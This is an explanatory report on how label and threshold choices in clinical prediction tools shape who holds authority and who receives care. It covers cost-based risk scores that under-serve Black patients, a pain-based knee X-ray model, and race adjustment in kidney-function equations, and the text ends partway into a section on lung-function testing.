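# Power in the care team and the politics of health measurement in medical machine learning

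## How a clinical prediction tool works and who has a say in it

A clinical prediction tool is software that uses data a hospital already holds to estimate how likely something is to happen to a patient, such as a cardiac arrest, a dangerous infection or a return to hospital within the month. It makes the estimate with a model, a program that has learned how to do so from past records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, reports that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and 61% used it to simplify billing.

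The care team (the patient and the nurses, physicians and other staff who treat them together) usually sees the tool's output as a number on a screen or an alert on a phone. Other people had already decided much of what matters about that number when they chose what the model would predict and how high a score would trigger a response. This raises the questions of what patients and staff gain or lose when developers pick one measure of health over another, and who gains or loses authority, meaning the recognised right to make a decision that others must act on, once the tool is in use.

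### From the record to the bedside

A clinical prediction tool uses a model trained on labelled patient records. The model turns a patient's record into a score, and if the score crosses a set threshold, the tool sends an alert meant to prompt action. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how each step works at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, which builds its own models.

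Nurses enter vital signs, physicians enter diagnoses and orders, and laboratories return results. SickKids copies all of this into 18 linked tables every day. Each blood pressure reading has two times recorded, when a nurse took it and when it reached the record. A live model can use only data already in the record, so if a nurse is too busy to enter a reading for two hours, the model can't use it during that time.

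Developers then choose a label, the recorded quantity they train the model to predict. One SickKids project first aimed to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. But every transplant recipient had already been on the waiting list, so predicting a transplant would have given the cardiologists information they already had. The team changed the label to death or placement on the waiting list.

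The model learns which patterns in older records went together with the label, then gives each new patient a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. When the score is above a set threshold, the tool triggers an action, often an alert. One SickKids project needs its predictions every morning before rounds, and another needs them at a fixed time before surgery. A prediction helps only if somebody acts differently because of it, and SickKids takes on a project only where knowing the risk would change the care. For children likely to vomit during cancer treatment, for example, the plan is to bring their anti-sickness drugs into line with the guidelines.

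### One ward, three thresholds

Suppose a ward admits 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model scores every patient once. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Here is the same model at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis caught | Sepsis missed | False alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
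|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25/50 = 50% | 25/50 = 50% |
| 0.15 | 100 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 35/50 = 70% | 35/100 = 35% |
| 0.05 | 225 | 45 | 5 | 180 | 45/50 = 90% | 45/225 = 20% |

If each alert takes an hour of nursing time, for repeat vital signs, blood samples and a call to the physician, nurses spend 50 hours on alerts at the strict setting and 225 at the loose one. At the loose setting, 20 more septic patients get early attention, but the extra 175 hours probably come from time nurses would have spent on other patients.

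The last few cases take the most extra alerts to catch. Lowering the alert threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 catches 10 more patients but adds 125 alerts, or 12.5 for each extra patient. The tradeoff is similar on real wards. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score*, which compares bedside scoring systems for frail older patients, estimates that a more sensitive alarm rule on a 24-bed ward would detect one more true event every ten days but add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false.

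*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows that data alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how benefits and harms are weighed. If 100 patients all have a risk of exactly t, acting on them brings the benefit of a caught case, B, to 100t of them and the harm of a false alert, C, to the other 100(1 − t). The two balance when t × B = (1 − t) × C, which gives t = C / (C + B). In the paper's example, a model for ovarian cancer, the harm of an unnecessary intervention counts as 5 and the benefit of timely detection as 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Many researchers instead pick the threshold that produces the fewest errors. For the cancer model that gives 31%, and sensitivity drops from 98% to 88%, because the rule counts a missed cancer as no worse than a needless intervention. By the same arithmetic,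 a threshold of 0.05 on the invented ward makes one caught case worth 19 false alerts, while a threshold of 0.30 makes it worth a little over two.

The formula adds up B and C as though one person bore both. On a ward, the nurse bears most of the burden of a false alert, and the patient bears most of the harm from a missed case. Physicians also tend to value outcomes differently from patients. Wynants and colleagues judge that patients' views "ultimately matter more", but patients seldom take part when a hospital sets the threshold.

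The work can also shift between groups of staff. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose alerts recommend a palliative care consultation for patients at high risk of dying. If specialists are scarce, the hospital may want half of the alerts to be correct. A threshold that achieves this gives about 7 alerts a month and catches 39 of the 205 patients the model is meant to find. A looser threshold catches 154 of them with about 49 alerts a month, but it depends on the patient's primary team reviewing the alerts before calling a specialist. This saves the specialists time by giving the primary team more work. At SickKids, the clinical team sees figures like these and makes the choice.

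Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the threshold at which a tool sends an alert. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes software for predicting deterioration that had a threshold of 0.72 in its configuration file, with no derivation behind it. In a test on 160,748 stretches of patient data, 621 crossed the threshold, and the tool caught 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers replaced the threshold. If a hospital had used it, most deteriorating patients would have received no alert, and nobody would have deliberated over that outcome.

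### Deciding, recording and taking the blame

"Power" here covers three things, which often fall to different people. The first is authority to make decisions, such as buying the tool, setting the threshold, or ordering the antibiotic. The second is control over what goes into the record, and therefore over what a model can learn or detect. The third is exposure to blame when a patient comes to harm. The table gives a simplified picture of a US hospital, where the attending physician is the senior doctor responsible for a patient's treatment.

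| Party | Can decide | Influence on the record | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to accept treatment | What to tell staff, and whether to seek care at all | Little blame, most of the harm |
| Nurse | Whom to check first, when to call a physician | Vital signs, notes and their timing | Complaints or discipline over a missed alert |
| Attending physician | Diagnosis, treatment, whether to override the tool (not follow its output) | Diagnoses, orders, notes | Malpractice claims |
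| Hospital management | Which tool to buy, who receives alerts, often the threshold | Rules for documentation and coding | Lawsuits, penalties, reputation |
| Software vendor | Label, training data, default settings | The fields and menus that staff fill in | Contract disputes, some lawsuits |
| Insurer | What it will pay for | The codes it demands on a claim | Appeals, lawsuits |
| Regulator | Which tools need review, what vendors must disclose | Definitions of official quality measures | Political criticism |

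Vendors have more say in these tools than a visitor to the ward would guess. In a brief by Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their record-system vendor, though half also built some themselves. When a hospital buys a tool, the vendor has usually chosen the label before any clinician there sees a score. Of the hospitals, 66% named a dedicated committee as accountable for evaluating the tools, 60% named department leaders, and three-quarters named more than one body. Having several bodies may mean several independent checks, as the brief suggests by comparing the arrangement with risk control in banks, or each body may assume another is looking. Most respondents were chief information officers, so the survey can't show which is true.

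The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now decides how to regulate a prediction tool partly by how much room a clinician has to disagree with it, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. A program that analyses a patient's data and sounds an alarm for sepsis is a medical device. The FDA does not actively enforce its rules on a program that estimates the risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is that people tend to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which is called automation bias, and do so more when they have no time to weigh anything else.

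From January 2025, a separate US rule required certified record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offered, including who paid for the tool, which data it was trained on and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a regulation, finalised in October 2026, that removes this requirement. The change takes effect around the turn of the year, on the dates in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals can still negotiate for the information, and large ones may well get it.

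Nurses and physicians have more control over the record than their formal rank suggests, but tools that rely on it miss some of what they know. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that vital signs and laboratory values often reach the record late or inconsistently, and that clinicians often notice a patient deteriorating before the standard scores do. Most records have no field for a nurse's unease at the bedside, so a model trained on the usual fields cannot use it.

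Blame for decisions made with a clinical prediction tool tends to fall on the clinicians at the bedside. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an essay on AI and care in Africa, raises the concern that practitioners answer for decisions shaped by systems they did not design and cannot easily challenge, so that "responsibility remains local while epistemic authority is external" (epistemic authority being the standing to be believed). *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* adds that a clinician cannot oversee a tool if the hospital supplies neither the information nor the time to inspect its output. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed sharing responsibility among developer, hospital and clinician. These arguments concern how things should work and do not establish how often clinicians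 have actually been blamed for a tool.

Authority can also shift without any change in job descriptions. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) draws on interviews and studies in which people planning their future care grew wary of systems that seemed to "improve" their stated wishes, because the software then looked like an authority over them instead of their representative. In hospitals, an alert may go to a nurse who must persuade a physician to act on it, as with Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital.

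### How need becomes a number

Someone had to choose how to count the ward's 50 sepsis cases, which this report has so far taken as given. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides terms for this kind of choice, drawn from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is something people care about but cannot record directly, such as need for care. A proxy is a recordable quantity that stands in for it, such as spending. When developers train a model to predict that proxy in an exact form, such as next year's insurance payments, the proxy becomes the label. For sepsis, the construct might be the illness itself, the proxy a physician's judgement that the patient has it, and the label a code entered in the chart by the time of discharge.

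Every proxy contains error, and averaging removes only some kinds of it. Jacobs and Wallach use height as their first example. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often and by more than women do, so collecting more profiles does not correct the average. Health care spending has the same defect as a measure of need, because it reflects a person's access to care as well as their illness. Researchers found this flaw in a widely used American risk score.

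Suppose 10 more patients in the invented ward had sepsis that nobody diagnosed, and the model flagged 4 of them at the loosest threshold. The hospital's table includes those 4 among its 180 false alerts. Counting all 60 patients who had sepsis, the tool caught 49, so its sensitivity was 82% rather than 90%, and its positive predictive value was 22% rather than 20%. Now suppose the 10 came mostly from a group whose complaints staff take less seriously. The model will tend to learn that people like them seldom get sepsis and give them lower scores. An accuracy check against the same records will not reveal the problem. This is why Jacobs and Wallach separate predictive performance from validity, meaning whether a number captures the construct at all. They treat validity as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of evidence.

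In practice developers rarely start from the construct. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, 7 of them in health care, about how they had arrived at their labels. Most worked with the data they already had. One wanted to predict the complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was correlated with laboratory values already in the dataset. That project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter with a tool for patients. Interviewees compromised on validity more readily than on predictive performance, which, unlike validity, comes as a single figure and for which several kept fixed cut-offs. But another interviewee, whose model predicted coeliac test results well, abandoned the idea of using it on everyone who came to the clinic after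 noticing that physicians had tested only patients who already looked ill. A sample of 15 people from the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how common these practices are.

### Measurement as a form of government

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) argues that measurement is already a form of governance, and mostly a hidden one. Getting from construct to label takes assumptions, and each assumption is a decision that reflects values about what matters and who counts. Inside a system, someone decides which data to use, what to predict and who may see the result. Around a system, someone decides that it is accurate, fair or ready for use, and "fair" is itself a construct with rival definitions. The 74% of hospitals that say they check their models for bias have each adopted some measure of bias, whether or not anyone debated it.

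Jacobs also insists that a measure's validity includes the effects of using it, since use changes what is measured. The SickKids team warns of a version of this problem. If an alert prompts a treatment that prevents the crisis, the record shows a patient who was flagged and stayed well, which looks exactly like a false alarm. If the alert automatically orders a test, and the label is whether a clinician ordered that test, the alert begins to produce the label that counts it as correct. Yan and colleagues call this an open research problem.

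Jacobs's argument that choosing a label is a form of governance holds even if nobody intended to govern, because a label binds nurses and patients who had no part in choosing it, however casually someone chose it. The interviews in Guerdan and colleagues do suggest more improvisation than policy, as when a data scientist switches from a heart outcome to a kidney outcome because the results are better. They also weaken one obvious remedy, which is to ask developers to declare the values behind a label. Their answers will reveal little if they chose the label because no better data existed.

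*Machine learning and health need better values* (Ghassemi and Mohamed, 2022) examines where the values in medical machine learning come from. Machine learning prizes openness, reproducibility and scale. Medicine brings respect for persons and the duty to do no harm, while providers and companies bring efficiency and profit. These values can conflict. Fast publication gets ahead of the slow trials that patients need. Reusing old records is cheap, but it carries forward the unequal treatment they contain. A hospital may cite privacy when it refuses to share data with outsiders, yet sell the same data to brokers. Better privacy technology would not settle that dispute, which is about money and control. Because labels come from human judgements, a model learns what doctors do, which may differ from what they say they do. Ghassemi and Mohamed see this as both a danger and an opportunity, because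 the difference can expose poor care that nobody had noticed.

The essay relies on chosen examples and does not measure how often these conflicts arise. Its most useful claim for the study of authority is that a community's values often depend on who holds power in it, including regulators. Ghassemi and Mohamed warn that if regulators judge a technology by averages, companies may neglect how it performs for minorities. In the invented ward, the tool would still have 90% sensitivity if it caught all 40 septic patients from the majority but only 5 of the 10 from a minority.

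## Predicting cost, illness or pain

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive and places are few, so managers use a model to score every patient and start with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The managers want to find the people with the greatest need for care, but developers across the industry trained their models to predict how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for need.

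The choice of label had a large effect on who got help. In one hospital's data, the share of Black patients at the top of the list nearly doubled when the model was trained to predict illness instead of cost.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had data that outside researchers seldom get: a commercial model's inputs, scores and label, along with records of what happened to the patients afterwards. The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, under contracts that made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. The main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

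The model used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but its developers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent background data to the patient's primary care physician and asked the physician to consider enrolment.

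Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. A count of conditions ignores severity, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Earlier trials and long-term studies suggest that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

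The researchers ran a simulation to show how this affected places in the programme. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Yet the model predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity arose because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. They also had less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

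Simpler checks would have missed the problem too. Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, against 1.2 for White patients. But they also cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and made up about 18% of the patients above the automatic threshold but only 12% of the sample. An administrator who saw only the cost and threshold figures could have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients.

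Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, and to how the health system treats Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black physician were more likely to take up recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White physician. Obermeyer and colleagues do not estimate how much each factor contributes to the gap, but the cost label would be a poor guide to need whichever dominated.

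### How a perfect cost prediction can misjudge illness

A short derivation shows that better prediction would not have helped. Let R be the score, C the patient's cost next year, N the number of chronic conditions, and G the patient's group. A score is calibrated for cost when, at each score r, average cost is the same in both groups:

E[C | R = r, G = A] = E[C | R = r, G = B] = r

This leaves the average number of conditions at that score, E[N | R = r, G], free to differ. Suppose spending is proportional to illness, but at a different rate in each group, so that C = k × N, with k equal to k_A in group A and k_B in group B. Then

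E[N | R = r, G = A] = r / k_A and E[N | R = r, G = B] = r / k_B

Black and white patients with the same predicted cost are equally ill only if the health system spends the same per condition on both groups. If it doesn't, making the cost prediction more accurate does not close the gap in illness between them. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health."

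In an invented case, spending is $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,400 in group B. The model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar, and the programme admits anyone predicted to cost $10,000 or more.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 (admitted) | $8,400 |
| 7 | $14,000 (admitted) | $9,800 |
| 8 | $16,000 (admitted) | $11,200 (admitted) |

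A person in group A qualifies for the programme with 5 conditions, while a person in group B needs 8. Suppose the groups are equally ill, each with 50 people who have 5 conditions, 30 with 6, 20 with 7 and 10 with 8. The cost label then admits all 110 people from group A and 10 from group B. If developers change the label to the number of conditions and the programme keeps its 120 places, the cut-off becomes 6 conditions for both groups.

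| Label | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Total conditions among those admitted | Total yearly spending of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $10,000 or more | 110 | 10 | 730 | $1,412,000 |
| Conditions, 6 or more | 60 | 60 | 800 | $1,360,000 |

Fifty people in group A, each with 5 conditions, lose their places to fifty people in group B with 6 or 7. Those who lose their places are also ill, and for them the change is a cut in care. A manager who tracked only spending would barely notice the change, because spending on the admitted patients falls by less than 4%.

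Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is distinct from others in the literature and harder to detect. The invented case suggests that it is harder to detect because the usual test compares a model's predictions with its label, and here they agree exactly for both groups.

### What happened when the researchers changed the label

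Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It gives their share of each outcome and the share of them who were Black.

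| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and none did badly on the others, so a developer comparing only their accuracy could reasonably have chosen any of the three. The racial make-up of the top group differed much more between models, and a developer who never calculated it would not have known that the choice mattered.

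The 26.7% is a better guide to what relabelling can achieve than the 46.5% in the paper's abstract. The simulation that produced the 46.5% used patients' actual illness in the year the score was meant to predict, which is unknown at enrolment. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, whereas a new model re-ranks everyone. The 46.5% is probably best read as a measure of how large the disparity was.

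The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. On one measure of bias, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At publication, they were still working on a version for actual use.

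The hospital's physicians could correct the score, since for most patients the tool only prompted them to consider enrolment. They corrected it slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the physicians' judgement. Still, the developer's choice of label had far more influence on who got help than the physicians' later decisions, and patients had no say in either.

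Developers who cannot replace a bad label may be able to reduce the harm by withholding some inputs. In the invented case, suppose the label remains spending but the model receives only the number of conditions. It cannot distinguish the groups, so it predicts $1,700 per condition for everyone, which is $300 too low for group A and $300 too high for group B. The cost predictions are less accurate, but they rank patients correctly by illness.

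*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that leaving an input out of a model trained on a proxy can improve predictions of the true outcome. This happens if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the input is unrelated to the true outcome, or rises with either the proxy or the true outcome and falls with the other. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with that input. Past spending is such an input in the invented case, because among people with the same number of conditions it predicts future bills but carries no information about illness.

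They tested the idea on a synthetic dataset released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which imitates the statistical patterns of the real records without exposing patients. One model predicted future cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

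The condition is hard to check because it depends on how an input relates to the true outcome, and developers use a proxy because they lack data on that outcome. They have to assume the relation or collect a small sample to estimate it. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) address the same gap with causal diagrams. They propose criteria for when a proxy counts as biased and how far it can support conclusions about fairness on the real construct, and they test these criteria on synthetic care-management data.

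### Training on patients' reports of pain

The choice of label can also help patients whom the existing measure has served badly. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than White Americans even when their X-rays get the same grade. The grade may miss damage inside the knee, in which case surgery or physiotherapy may help. Or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, may make the same damage hurt more, in which case psychosocial support makes more sense.

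Hospitals everywhere store X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find, according to slides on the National Academies website. A developer who used the data a hospital already had would therefore train a model to reproduce the radiologist's grade, and the model would miss whatever the grade misses. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), whose study the slides summarise, used data from a federally funded research project that had collected both. They analysed 4,172 of its 4,796 participants, who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it.

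Researchers trained an image-recognition network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people. Each observation paired an X-ray with the patient's pain score for one knee. They tested the network on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295 people. On the 100-point pain scale, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for 32% of the gap between lower-income and other patients, compared with 16% for the grade, and for 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8% for the grade.

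The network's scores still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race and income, and they beat the radiologists' grade within each group. This suggests that the network was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain on that basis. The mix of patients in the training data mattered a good deal. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times.

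The researchers applied a rule from earlier work that treats a knee as a candidate for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe arthritis. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The researchers set the cut-off so that both methods rated the same number of knees as severe, so the increase came entirely from changing which knees counted as severe. Black patients in the data had been less likely than others to have knee surgery and about twice as likely to receive opioids.

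The study did not follow patients through surgery, so it did not show that the extra candidates would have done well afterward. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on, and all the data came from a single research project. The network explains little of the variation in pain between individual patients, about 16% compared with 10% for the grade.

According to the slides, if an image predicts pain, then the pain is in the knee and not in the patient's head. But a low score is no evidence that a patient is exaggerating, because by that last figure the network does not account for most of the variation in pain. Training a model on patients' reports of pain gives those reports more weight than a radiologist's grade does, but a busy clinic could still use the resulting score to overrule the next patient who reports pain.

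### Problems that remain with a better label

Predicting illness instead of cost helps only to the extent that illness is recorded accurately. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data differ from data in other machine learning applications because both the inputs and the label contain errors. A model can therefore reproduce or even magnify existing mistakes. A model trained on diagnoses misses illnesses that nobody diagnosed, like the 10 uncounted sepsis cases on the invented ward, and partly predicts who goes to the doctor. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for people using more care because insurance pays for it, and a model trained on records of care will treat that extra use as a sign of illness.

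This also affects the relabelled care-management score. Suppose a quarter of the conditions in the invented group B are never diagnosed. A person in that group then needs 8 real conditions to have 6 on record. Group B's entry point returns to 8, as it was under the cost label, while group A's stays at 6.

A model trained on accurate records can still predict the wrong thing. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes models that computer scientists trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Physicians explained that this was probably because they knew pneumonia was dangerous for these patients and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them.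 A hospital that followed the model would have sent patients with asthma home.

The deaths were counted correctly, but they occurred under the care patients actually received, and the physicians wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the quantity a model predicts differs from the one decision makers have in mind, usually because they are thinking of a hypothetical situation. Tal distinguishes it from recording errors, such as a positive test entered as negative, and from tests that miss a disease. It also goes beyond the use of cost in place of illness, because it persists even when label and target are the same kind of thing, as they were here. Choosing a better label reduces the bias but cannot remove it, since no hospital has records of what would happen if all patients got equal care.

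Tal looks to metrology, the science of measurement, for a remedy. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. The scientists who run atomic clocks estimate how far their conditions depart from this ideal and report the resulting uncertainty. Tal wants developers to do the same, reporting accuracy against the quantity clinicians care about. On this view, the usual accuracy figures for medical models are too high because they measure only agreement with the label.

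The comparison with clocks makes medical measurement look more reliable than it is. Physicists have well-tested theories of how heat and magnetic fields affect an atom, while estimates of how a patient would have fared under different treatment depend on much weaker assumptions. Tal doesn't estimate how large the bias is across medical tools, and it is probably small for some of them, but care management is a clear example. Managers want to know who would benefit from extra nursing, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge is a causal question. The industry avoids that question by assuming that the people with the greatest need would benefit most. Choosing patients by a perfect count of their illnesses would still rely on that assumption.

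### Whether payers may reasonably predict cost

An insurer could reply that it pays for the programme to save money, not to measure illness, and that the patients with the highest future costs offer the most potential savings. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable on these grounds. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also judged ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that spending sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Spending also reflects severity to some extent, whereas a count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure.

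Even a payer that wants to save money should predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. They also raise spending on primary care and help at home, and do not lower costs overall. A model trained to predict avoidable costs captured 21.5% of them in its top-risk group, against 18.7% for the total-cost model. It also raised the share of Black patients in that group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Much of the disparity came from predicting total costs, which served the payer's stated purpose poorly.

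Physicians who receive a list of "high-risk" patients will assume that it ranks people by medical need unless the payer tells them otherwise. An insurer may decide to spend its money on expensive patients, but a physician who knew that the list ranked patients by expected cost could look harder for sick people missing from it. When Scientific American asked about the findings, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

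The case for predicting cost is stronger when the prediction sets a payment. Under Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy members and avoiding sick ones, so Medicare adjusts it by the member's expected cost. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes the current formula as predicting spending from a person's demographic characteristics and diagnoses. Cost is the construct itself here, since the insurer will have to pay the member's bills.

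The formula's developers fit it to past spending records from traditional Medicare, and Stanford HAI warns that this can perpetuate disparities in access and spending. If a group has received too little care, a formula that accurately predicts its costs will set low payments for that group, leaving insurers less money to provide the care it lacks.

Cost labels are therefore still used on a very large scale in 2026. Medicare Advantage covers more than half of all people on Medicare and accounts for more than $450 billion of spending a year. It is less clear how many care-management tools like those Obermeyer and colleagues examined still predict cost, and no public count appears to exist. One manufacturer had begun testing a replacement label in 2019, but the study did not name the company, which never had to disclose publicly what it then sold. Hospitals can ask their vendors what the tools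 predict, but they will soon have no federal disclosure rule to support the request.

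## Race adjustment in lung, kidney and cognitive measurements

The care-management model did not use race as an input, but it still disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted spending. Several older medical equations include a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race, so two people with identical test results can get different diagnoses. Doctors relied on these equations for decades before hospitals adopted machine learning, and the adjusted results remain in the records that developers now use to train models.

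### One blood test, two kidney estimates

Measuring kidney function directly is cumbersome, so laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and use an equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute. In the United States, a transplant candidate who is not yet on dialysis starts accumulating waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower.

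A widely used equation from 2009, known as CKD-EPI, works like this for a man with raised creatinine:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if his record lists him as Black

Suppose a man of 50 has a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre. The creatinine term is 0.181 and the age term is 0.704, so the estimate is 141 × 0.181 × 0.704, or 18.0. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.8.

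| Equation | Estimate | Can build up waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, recorded as Black | 20.8 | No |
| 2009, recorded as any other race | 18.0 | Yes |
| 2021 replacement, without race | 19.1 | Yes |

The race term sets a stricter threshold for Black patients, because multiplying their estimated kidney function by 1.159 and comparing the result with 20 is equivalent to comparing the unadjusted estimate with 17.3. If a Black patient's unadjusted estimate falls by two points a year, it takes about 16 months to drop from 20 to 17.3, and the patient accrues no waiting time for a transplant during those months. An earlier equation, MDRD, multiplied the estimate by 1.210, which put the effective threshold at 16.5.

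Removing race also affected other patients, because researchers refitted the 2021 equation to everyone. For a 50-year-old White man with a creatinine level of 3.45, the estimate rose from 19.5 under the old equation to 20.7 under the new one, so he now waits longer to qualify.

### The history of the lung-function test

Race entered lung testing much earlier. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, both in total and in the first second. Clinicians compare the result with the volume expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height, since taller people, for example, have larger lungs. For most of the past century, many clinicians also matched on race. The expected volume was lower for Black patients, so the same measurement looked healthier for them.

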